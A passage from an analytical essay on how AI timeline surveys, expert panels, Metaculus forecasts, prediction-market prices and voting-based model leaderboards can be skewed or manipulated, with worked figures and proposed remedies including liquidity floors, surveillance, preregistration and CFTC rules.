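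## Surveys and expert panels on AI timelines

A timeline survey can give dates decades apart even if everyone answers honestly. The date depends on whom the organizers invite, who replies, and how the organizers word the milestone and combine the answers. A survey usually produces several figures, and readers mostly see only one.

### How answers become a year

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a good example because its organizers published their methods in detail. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for a reply and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on the risks of AI, paid for the project.

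For each milestone, respondents gave three date-probability pairs, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate the chance of reaching the milestone by any given year. They then averaged the curves, and the headline year is when the average reaches 50%.

The headline date is when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, which isn't the same as the median answer. Suppose one researcher sees a 50% chance within 10 years, another sees a 50% chance within 20, and a third thinks it will never happen. The median answer is 20 years. But if the first two each assume a constant yearly chance, the average of the three curves doesn't reach 50% for 29 years. Some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Such answers lower the average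 in every year and make the headline date later.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The survey's respondents answered one of two questions about nearly the same milestone. One group of 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their averaged forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047. Another 774 people estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their averaged forecast reached 50% in 2116.

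An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both questions were about what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the first question included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before answering the second, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to go, and thinking about these hard cases may have made full automation seem further away.

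*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in the first survey of the series, which had 352 replies.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Question format also affects the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. For the "every task" milestone, the first format gave 17 years and the second gave 34. The researchers weighted the two equally. Using only one format, they would have published either 2040 or 2057.

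Whoever writes the questions for a survey this size has far more influence over the result than any respondent, or even a small group of dishonest ones. If 50 of the 1,714 respondents had secretly agreed to say that machines would certainly do every task by 2030, and had otherwise answered like everyone else, they would have raised the averaged curve in 2047 by about 1.5 percentage points. The curve rose by an average of two points a year between 2027 and 2047, so the headline date would have moved roughly one year earlier.

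Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative than the forecast dates themselves. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers newly contacted in 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the 2016 and 2022 results. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period. The 2023 survey added four venues, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the new venues probably don't explain the change.

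### Who replies

Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, half of whom expect human-level AI soon and half of whom expect it late. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, the organizers get 100 early answers and 50 late ones, an overall response rate of 15%, the same as in the AI Impacts survey. Even if everyone answers honestly, two thirds of the respondents expect human-level AI soon, compared with half of the researchers surveyed.

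Inviting more people wouldn't help. With 100,000 invitations, the organizers would get 15,000 replies, and two thirds of them would still expect AI soon. The margin of error would shrink from about 7.5 percentage points to 0.75, so the wrong answer would look more certain.

Self-selection may have affected an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked 170 people working in AI when machines would reach human level. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that the group most eager to complete the survey was researchers trying to build general intelligence, who might well expect it to arrive sooner than others do. Only 29 of the 170 came from a list of the field's 100 most-cited authors.

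Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias from who chose to reply. They paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, though their emails linked to the earlier surveys. They also compared public information on samples of people who had and hadn't replied. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. If 40% of the people invited were in Asia, their lower response rate would have made the headline date too late by less than a year.

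The check can't cover beliefs, the trait that matters most, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply believe. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so the sample wasn't full of enthusiasts, but response rates could still have differed two to one, as in the example.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A standing panel avoids some of this because the same people answer repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute started one in June 2025 with AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, which suggests more thought than a typical opinion poll gets.

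The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median forecast of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, from a survey between April 20 and May 11. Both forecasts are for a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

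The panelists gave the chance that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and the year in which this would happen if it did. Someone who expects the panel to argue for three years about whether the system exists should therefore give a later date than they would for the system itself.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. The 50% chance by 2050 assumes that it does, which implies an overall chance of about 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, or about 60% overall. Linear interpolation between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because the medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other. By the panel's own figures, a headline that "experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early.

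A footnote in the same post defines the milestone differently, as AI outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a journalist who copied the footnote's definition would attach the date to the wrong event.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* and its report after readers objected to how the post presented a question about what the panel would later conclude. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that another of the institute's summaries left out important nuance about when AI would out-forecast superforecasters. Good Judgment's business is built on superforecasters, so it has a reason to object to a summary that makes them look replaceable.

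Some panels are much smaller. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), from METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, describes a pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. In groups that small, replacing one panelist can move the median by years.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

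The two surveys were run differently. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Half of them got questions about 2027 instead of 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff and didn't weight their answers.

Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those responses. Assuming the highest rate, 21%, the public's 39% would have been 31% if all those people had said no when pressed and 52% if all had said yes, both far below 91%.

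Selective response among the staff can't easily explain the gap either. To turn a true 39% into 91%, staff who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to answer as staff who don't. But Anthropic employs a tiny share of the population, and people who expect AI to transform science are much more likely to want to work there, so a 16-fold difference in the likelihood of joining the company is quite plausible.

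Experience with AI may also explain some of the disagreement between staff and the public. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. Both groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, so they seem to disagree mainly about how fast it will improve.

Some of the other questions were worded identically but referred to different things for different respondents. On average, workers in the general public expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. A nurse and a programmer who agreed completely about the future of AI would still give different answers because their jobs differ.

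The public's answers can also change quickly. When Morning Consult asked again in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Anyone quoting "the public's view" could choose either figure, though the share among staff would be far higher than both.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

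The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast for the first milestone gave it only a 50% chance before 2029.

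The group's biggest reason for the revision was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Under the group's own model, a speed-up as large as the one METR's estimate implied had less than a 4% chance, so a big revision makes sense. But a widely read forecast now depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company.

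### How much of the disagreement is real

| Source | Date | Who answered | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
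| Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% |
| Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | US adults | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Six authors | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Making a Nobel-level discovery requires much less than doing every job, so someone could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and full automation after 2050. Anthropic's 91% figure therefore doesn't contradict the expert panel's 2050 date.

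The AI Futures Project and the expert panel do disagree. Multiplying the panel's answers as before gives about a 20% chance by 2039, compared with the AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028. The definitions mostly make this gap more striking, because the AI Futures Project's bar of outperforming top experts is harder to meet than the panel's bar of outperforming the 90th percentile. The panel's conditions about cost, commercial release and agreement among panelists make its milestone harder to meet, but they would have to delay it by many years to explain the gap.

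Timing explains some of the difference between the panel's forecast and the group's. The panel answered about six months before the METR estimate that changed the group's forecast, and some panelists may have changed their minds since. The rest of the difference is probably due to who answered, since the six authors had been working on scenarios of rapid automation for years.

Some forecasts can't be compared at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report graded its ten predictions from the previous year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, but it is hard to see how anyone could grade the AGI prediction without a definition.

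### Metaculus

On Metaculus, forecasters can change their answers at any time, and the site gives more weight to recent ones. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to

e^√n.

When a forecasting site asks a question about a date, each forecaster submits a probability curve. The site takes a weighted average of the curves, and people usually quote the date at which the average reaches 50%.

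More than a thousand people have forecast on each of the site's best-known questions about general AI, but most of their forecasts get very little weight. With 1,000 forecasters, the newest 42 forecasts have half the total weight. If ten more people then join, their forecasts get 15% of the total.

If all ten newcomers are certain that the event will happen before the current headline date, the overall average reaches 50% when everyone else's average reaches about 41%. If everyone else's average rises by 3 points a year, the headline date moves about three years earlier. The effect fades as other people update their forecasts. The ten would lose points if they turned out to be wrong, but that may not bother someone who wants to influence public perception. They could also be sincere forecasters who had just read some exciting news.

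A combined forecast can change entirely because different people are forecasting, even if nobody changes their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters for this reason.

The resolution rules affect the date too. Metaculus's main general AI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions. An AI that could do every office job wouldn't count until somebody had connected it to a robot and shown it building the car. The expert panel's milestone covers only non-physical work, so someone could give a later date for the Metaculus question than for the panel's without contradicting themselves.

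An easier question about "weakly general" AI has no robot requirement but still requires one system to pass several specific tests, including an old video game. Developers may have little reason to run those tests on a new model. AI could therefore be able to pass them well before anyone runs them, so forecasters have to predict what testers will do as well as what the technology can do.

### Do forecasters shade their dates?

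Some people suspect that developers predict early dates to attract investors, and that safety advocates do so to win support for regulation. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or substantial slowing of frontier AI in the same post that announces their 2027 forecast. Anthropic's staff may own shares in the company, which becomes more valuable if investors expect rapid progress.

But the belief could easily have come first. Someone who honestly concludes that AI will replace the best researchers within a year has a reason to campaign for a pause, and someone who expects AI to change the world has a reason to join a company building it. We'd expect an early date from either of them, whether or not they were skewing their forecast.

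Company leaders may also forecast earlier dates because they know more. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts, from an article arguing that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, were also too slow.

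AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much less flattering to company leaders. By September, it had counted one success and four failures, including failed predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Five settled predictions is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions. The two assessments also contradict each other less than they seem to, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a failure on the Ledger but only slightly optimistic by Todd's standard.

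The expert panel's short-term forecasts support Todd's view. In the spring survey, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the best AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The panel was probably too cautious about this benchmark, but that doesn't show that 2050 is too late a forecast for AI replacing professionals in every occupation.

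The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Deliberate exaggeration would produce this kind of error, but so would sincere enthusiasm. The forecasters published the unflattering result themselves, and some had moved their predicted dates later during 2025, which a campaigner who only wanted to sound urgent would be unlikely to do. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because admitting mistakes also makes a forecaster more persuasive.

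None of these results shows that anyone gave a date they didn't believe. Surveys are poorly suited to detecting this because they record people's answers with nothing to compare them to. Better evidence would be a private forecast that contradicted a public one, large personal bets against the published date, or a message asking colleagues to answer a survey in a particular way, like the email that exposed the Berlin party's campaign. Coordinated answers might also produce a cluster of nearly identical forecasts submitted at the same time, but a big news story could produce one too.

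## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Most of these weaknesses have a proposed remedy, but hardly anyone has tested one on a live indicator. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from experiments and trading records that suggest which weaknesses matter.

### Newsrooms and others who quote prices

Free Systems wants broadcasters to adopt a liquidity floor, a minimum depth below which they won't report a market's price. Depth is easy to check because the big venues already display their order books. But the floor would leave many AI questions without a price that broadcasters could report. If the floor required that moving a price by five points cost at least $10,000, more than half of the technology contracts in Ibrahim and Zaki's estimates would fail, since their median cost was $8,144.

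A floor might also prevent fewer bad stories than expected, because newspapers rarely quote obscure markets. Based on Ibrahim and Zaki's citation rates, ignoring the least prominent 40% of markets would have removed only about 11% of the citations that followed abrupt price moves. Newsletters and social media probably quote more of the small markets, and no floor applies to them.

Someone could also raise a thin market above the depth floor by posting large offers and withdrawing them later. Averaging depth over a day would make this riskier, because other traders would have time to accept the offers.

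(The Kalshi investor that pays the essay's author for consulting is the venture capital company a16z crypto, and the author also has consulting income from Meta. A floor would keep some of Kalshi's prices off the air, so this recommendation doesn't obviously favor the investor, though the essay does defend prediction markets in general.)

Free Systems also suggests that venues give television an average price instead of the last trade. A time-weighted average weights each price by how long it lasted. If someone pushes a price from 50% to 60% for an hour, the 24-hour average rises by only 0.4 points. This works well against brief spikes, but not against the small pushes on Manifold, three quarters of which remained after a week. The average is also slow to reflect real news. If news moved a price from 50% to 80% six hours ago, the 24-hour average is still 57.5%.

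A volume-weighted average weights each price by the number of shares traded at it, which can make manipulation worse in a thin market. Suppose people trade 1,000 shares at 50 cents during the day, and a manipulator then buys 2,000 at an average of 57 cents. The volume-weighted average is nearly 55 cents, even if the market price returns to 50 a minute later.

Ibrahim and Zaki propose that journalists treat odds like a quotation from a source. An article would give the venue, the contract's wording, the time, the recent trading volume, and whether the price had just moved on unusually one-sided trading. This takes a sentence or two and would have helped readers of the story about a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing training. It is unknown whether these details would change what readers believe, and Ibrahim and Zaki leave that to future experiments. A large volume figure could even make an unreliable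 price look more trustworthy.

### A test on one AI market

Polymarket's contract on Anthropic going public at a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion is a useful test because its headline price of 65.5% in early November 2026 looked precise.

A buyer paid 68.3 cents and a seller received about 62.7, a wide spread of 5.6 cents. Anyone could have raised the headline figure to about 68.2% by offering to buy at 68.2 cents, which would have cost nothing unless someone sold to them.

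The wide spread also makes a five-point move cheaper. To raise the midpoint to 70.5%, a trader would have to buy every share offered below about 70.6 cents and then bid just under that price. If sellers were offering 1,000 shares in that range, buying them would cost about $700. A reporter can replace my assumed 1,000 with the actual number from the order book.

Trading volume was moderate, at $67,976 on this outcome since the market opened. Whether anyone would notice an attempt to move the price depends on that day's volume, which the total doesn't show.

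An independent estimate would help most. Kalshi's LiveBench contract had one, from a panel whose median was about 25 points below the market. For the valuation contract, a reporter could at least check the prices of the other outcomes. The eight "yes" prices added up to 114%, and scaling them to total 100% lowers the 68.3% to 60%. I'd report this market as "somewhere around 60 to 68%", along with the trading volume, or leave it out.

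### Paying for deeper markets

Subsidies could make thin markets deeper. Polymarket pays liquidity rewards to traders who keep competitive offers in the order book. A LessWrong post titled *Proposal* asked donors for $55,000 to raise these rewards to $30 a day in ten AI markets for six months. At the time, Polymarket had about 25 AI markets and spent an average of $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, but only $5 a day went to its market on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

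The post argues that the most profitable traders ignore illiquid markets because they earn little there even when they are right. This is the attention problem from Hanson's theory, so the remedy at least targets the right weakness. The $30 figure is the author's guess, based on experience as a Polymarket trader. The author admits that they would gain from higher rewards and offered to stay out of the subsidized markets.

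Ezra Brodey ran a smaller pilot on Polymarket in 2023 with money raised through Manifund, a site that funds small projects. He put about $6,000 into six markets through an automated market maker and credited the program with about $76,000 of trading. By the time he assessed it, the program had lost about $4,400, nearly $3,000 of it on one question about Ukraine's counter-offensive. The only AI question, on the size of GPT-4, got $305.

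So a subsidy can increase trading, but the pilot didn't measure whether it made prices more accurate or harder to manipulate. Polymarket also asked for markets that would end within the year. This ruled out distant AI milestones, where the lack of trading seems to hurt accuracy most. Brodey agreed with a critic that automated market makers are a poor way to subsidize trading, because the biggest gains go to people who catch large price swings. He would have preferred to pay interest on shares.

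The constant-product rule gives a rough estimate of what protection costs. To make a push from 50% to 55% cost $8,144, a sponsor would need to put about $77,000 into the market maker, and could lose nearly all of it if the price moved close to 0% or 100%. The manipulator's expected loss would still be only about $390 if the right price was 50%.

Rewards can also attract fake activity. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) warned exchanges in August about the risk of wash trading in reward programs, according to *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* (Chmiel, 2026).

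### When depth helps the cheat

A deeper market's price is harder to manipulate, but depth also removes the protection that a thin market gives Arena, because a bettor who plans to rig the ranking can buy more shares before the price rises.

In Castle's example, rigged votes raise a model's chance of finishing first from 20% to 70%. The bettor buys "yes" shares from a constant-product market maker until the price reaches 70%, and nobody else reacts.

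| "No" shares in the market maker | Cost of pushing the price from 20% to 25% | Expected gain from rigging, before paying for the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $155 | $1,267 |
| 10,000 | $1,547 | $12,670 |
| 100,000 | $15,470 | $126,700 |

Both columns grow in proportion to the market's size, but the cost of rigging Arena stays the same. Moving a model from second place to first costs an estimated $99,000, so the bettor loses heavily in the two smaller markets and gains about $28,000 in the largest. A donor who subsidizes a contract settled by Arena could therefore protect the contract's price but endanger the leaderboard. Donors would do better to check first how easily someone could rig the source, and subsidize only contracts whose sources are hard to rig.

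### Choosing and checking the source

The principles that govern US exchanges already prohibit them from listing contracts that are susceptible to manipulation (Brattle, *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation*, 2026). CFTC staff said in March that contracts "based on the actions of a single individual or small group" may be susceptible (O'Boyle, *Sports Contracts 'Based On Actions Of Single Individual' May Be Manipulation Risk*, 2026). That describes many AI contracts, since a handful of people decide when a company releases a model.

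*Different Markets* (2026) argues for keeping such contracts off exchanges, especially those on narrow outcomes that traders can influence, instead of relying on prosecution afterwards. It compares these contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which the law refuses to recognize because of the incentive it creates. Keeping them off exchanges would stop traders from profiting there by rigging Arena. It would also remove some of the most heavily traded AI markets, and bettors could move to venues outside US control.

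Kalshi's own rules bar anyone with influence over an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence", as quoted in Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026). Read literally, this bars anyone who votes on Arena from betting on Arena's ranking. But Kalshi doesn't know who votes there, so to enforce the rule it would have to match its customers against Arena's accounts.

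Delayed settlement addresses cases like the Spotify chart, where Kalshi paid out before Spotify removed the fake streams. At 4% annual interest, a one-week wait costs a winner less than a tenth of a percent. The delay only helps if the contract also says that the corrected figure counts. Polymarket's year-end contract instead uses the leaderboard as it stands at noon. If corrections count, traders will argue about which ones are legitimate.

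Settling bets on a week's average would help less with Arena than with Bitcoin. A bettor has to hold up an artificial Bitcoin price all week, but a rigged vote stays in a model's Arena score until Arena finds it, so the bettor would only have to vote a week earlier. Voting earlier would, however, give Arena more time to notice.

### Surveillance and trading halts

Free Systems recommends that venues look for coordinated accounts, sudden one-sided buying in thin markets, and spoofing, which means posting offers that the trader doesn't intend to honor. The best evidence that surveillance can work is the case of George Santos, a former congressman who bet on his own attendance at a speech. According to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026), the exchange found the suspicious trades itself, investigated them, and referred them to the CFTC. But Santos was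 posting publicly about his plans, which made him easier to catch than a buyer who said nothing.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose one in 200 of the roughly 45,000 price jumps that Ibrahim and Zaki found was deliberate. A detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 2,400 alarms, of which 180 would be real. Investigators would have to rule out about 12 false alarms for every deliberate jump they found.

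Comparing prices across venues could help identify manipulation. *Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets* (Newman, 2010) reports that after the Berlin party emailed its members in 1999, the party's price rose slowly until the last newspaper report before the election, then fell by 30%. A second market on the same election showed no similar rise. When a price climbs on only one venue and drops once the publicity ends, that is a good sign that someone moved it to influence public perception.

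The second Berlin market also took about a week to enroll new traders, while the first let them trade immediately. A waiting period might therefore stop a last-minute campaign. But the email had asked members to use only the first market, so the delay may not be what protected the second.

Outsiders could do some of this work too. Ibrahim and Zaki were able to study Polymarket because its trades are on a public blockchain. They suggest that other venues publish past prices, total buying and selling, and changes to contract rules, without identifying traders. They also suggest that news organizations require this in their data deals. CNN or Dow Jones could ask for it when they next renew their deals.

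The CFTC will require more identity data from the exchanges it regulates starting January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Knowing who is behind each account would help show whether 13 new accounts belong to 13 people, but not why their owners are trading.

A trading halt pauses the market after an abrupt move. Free Systems would follow the halt with a call auction, in which traders submit orders for a while and the venue then executes them all at one price. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Staff Urges Markets to Strengthen Volatility Controls*, exchanges must already have volatility controls, but CFTC staff want those controls to fit each market and not interfere unduly with trading.

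Trading halts would work against extreme pushes like Alexander's move from 4% to 95%, but other traders reversed that one within an hour anyway. A halt sensitive enough to catch a five-point push would stop trading constantly. A halt could also help the manipulator if the false price stayed visible during the pause, so the venue should show the earlier price instead.

### Leaderboards

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates that logins and limits on voting substantially raise the cost of rigging a leaderboard from outside, but it did not test this by attacking the live site. In simulations, detecting abnormal voters caught crude attacks but missed careful ones. A useful next step would be for Arena to let outside researchers cast rigged votes under supervision, then remove those votes and publish how many it had caught.

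None of this touches private testing. Developers could instead have to publish the score of every variant they tested, which is more useful than publishing the number of variants. With all the scores, a reader can estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck:

estimated true score = average score + (measured score − average score) × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the spread of the variants' true scores and σ is the measurement error. If the variants are equally good, τ is zero and the best estimate for the winner is the average. If τ is 20 points and σ is 6.3, the winner keeps 91% of its lead. Someone who knows only that there were 27 variants can't tell these cases apart.

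Companies would dislike revealing unfinished models and might pay for private panels of voters instead. They would then still be choosing the variant that people like best, but nobody outside the company could see them doing so.

Scoring a model only on votes cast after its release is a simpler remedy for luck. LMArena's proposed label would come off after 2,000 new votes, but the old votes would stay in the score. Discarding them would remove the selection error immediately, though the score would be less precise. A model with only 2,000 votes has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. I think the lost precision is acceptable, because a wide margin around an unbiased score is easier to interpret than a narrower one around an inflated score. Discarding old votes doesn't help if the company has tuned the variant to please voters, since the new voters will like it too.

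Reporting ranks as ranges shows when a lead is too small to settle the order. Arena already gave such a range for a Baidu model in first place, which could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 38th. But the range helps readers of an announcement only if the announcement includes it, and it doesn't account for rigged votes. Khosravi and Huo's method, which counts how many forged votes a lead could survive, would address rigging, but few readers would know how to interpret the result.

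An independent auditor with access to Arena's records could count the private variants, check which requests Arena refused, and see whether Arena treated companies differently after they became customers. Outsiders can only guess at these things. Singh and colleagues, for example, had to ask anonymous models who had made them. Arena would have to share sensitive data with the auditor, and if it also chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a conflict of interest much like Arena's own.

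### Surveys

A survey organizer can register the questions and the planned headline before collecting answers. Grace and colleagues got dates 69 years apart when they asked about tasks and about occupations. Registration wouldn't have helped them choose between the two questions, but it would stop an organizer from asking both and then promoting whichever date was more convenient.

Ibrahim and Zaki's own study illustrates the benefit. They wrote down in advance their guess that the biggest price moves would attract the most coverage, so they had to report that it was wrong. Their plan also covered 756 combinations of settings. If there had been no real effects, about 38 of those would still have looked significant at the usual 5% level, and an author without a plan could have picked one of them. The protection was incomplete because they had built their measuring tools using both years of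 data.

Publishing a survey's response rate lets readers work out how far nonresponse could skew the result. If 15% of those invited reply and two thirds of them expect human-level AI soon, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10% to 95%. The extremes are unlikely, since they would require either none or all of the people who didn't answer to expect it.

Publishing the raw data would let others recompute the headline result with a different method, such as taking the median answer instead of using the averaged curve. But if the panel has only 20 well-known experts, readers might recognize individuals from their answers, and the experts might therefore answer less candidly. Naming the sponsor takes little effort and lets readers know who chose the questions, but they still can't tell how much to adjust a forecast date for the sponsor's interests.

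All of this makes it easier to catch selective reporting. It does little about a respondent who gives a date they don't believe.

### What US law covers

The main rule is section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC applies through its Rule 180.1. According to Foley & Lardner, these provisions prohibit intentionally or recklessly using a manipulative scheme or deceit in connection with a swap. The CFTC considers event contracts to be swaps, which are a class of derivative. In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff reminded traders that this authority covers regulated prediction markets. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists wash sales, prearranged trades, disruptive trading and insider trading among the practices that staff said they could pursue.

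The Santos case, settled on July 31, was the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market. Santos bought contracts that would pay out if he attended the State of the Union address, posted about what he might wear, and sold after the price rose. He later posted a video insisting he would attend, but about 40 minutes later he began buying contracts that would pay out if he didn't. He sold those at a profit after posting from an airport. He gave up about $17,500 in profit, paid a penalty of the same size, and accepted a three-year trading ban, without admitting wrongdoing.

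An AI executive who hinted at a launch date while trading on it would be in much the same position. But leaving aside the ban and legal costs, a penalty equal to the profit makes cheating unprofitable on average only if the chance of being caught is more than half.

It is less clear whether the law covers someone who buys contracts purely to sway opinion. Under the older test that Newman describes, the CFTC must show that the accused could influence prices, meant to, and caused an "artificial" price. Newman argues that the idea of an artificial price makes no sense for elections. A court can compare the price of a wheat contract with the price of wheat, or with the same contract in earlier years. An election has no underlying good and happens only once, and the same is true of a contract on which company will lead in AI.

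Newman was writing before Rule 180.1 existed. The rule is about deception, and according to Foley & Lardner's summary, the trader doesn't have to be seeking a profit. Breen's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has said the agency would consider a case against anyone acting to "drive up the price artificially". So someone who trades to create a false headline could plausibly be liable.

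But the 2026 cases described here all involved people trading for profit, and Santos also made misleading statements. Someone who openly buys at a bad price and says nothing has a much better defense, especially if they can claim to believe in the bet. Free Systems recommends that regulators state explicitly that trading to sway opinion or news coverage counts as manipulation, which suggests that the law is not already clear.

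Courts may also want evidence of harm. When the CFTC tried to stop Kalshi's election contracts in 2024, it argued that misleading prices could affect donations and turnout. Breen writes that an appeals court found the evidence too weak to put Kalshi's earlier court win on hold, but said that proof of campaigns urging supporters to buy contracts could change the analysis. An email like the Berlin party's would provide that proof.

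*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that one of the CFTC's newest rules, approved on December 4, sets out how the agency will review contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or crime. A typical AI contract involves none of these. The day before, the CFTC proposed limits on advertising, including undisclosed promotion by influencers. Those limits could restrain some of the publicity around prices but not the trading behind them.

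The CFTC's authority also covers only some kinds of manipulation. Rigging Arena to win a bet on a US exchange might well count as a scheme connected to a swap, but other laws would have to cover rigging it to impress investors in an AI company, or slanting a survey, because neither involves an event contract.

### Automated forecasters and automated crowds

AI could supply the attention that thin markets lack. On Metaculus, the leading bots statistically tied with professional forecasters in summer 2026.

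Suppose a trader can earn $5 by correcting a manipulated market price. The trade isn't worthwhile for a person whose research costs $25, but it is if a program can research the question for 50 cents. Bots could check thousands of small markets this way, if venues allow them and someone funds their trades.

There are two reasons to expect less than this. First, Manifold already had automated traders when Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment, and they did not correct many of the false prices, although today's models forecast far better. Second, a bot that reads the market price, or news articles quoting it, may treat a manipulated price as evidence. If many bots run on the same model, they will tend to make this mistake together. Withholding the price from bots would help, but they would also lose any real information it contained. One summer's results are also weak evidence of how well bots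 would price an AI milestone in the 2030s.

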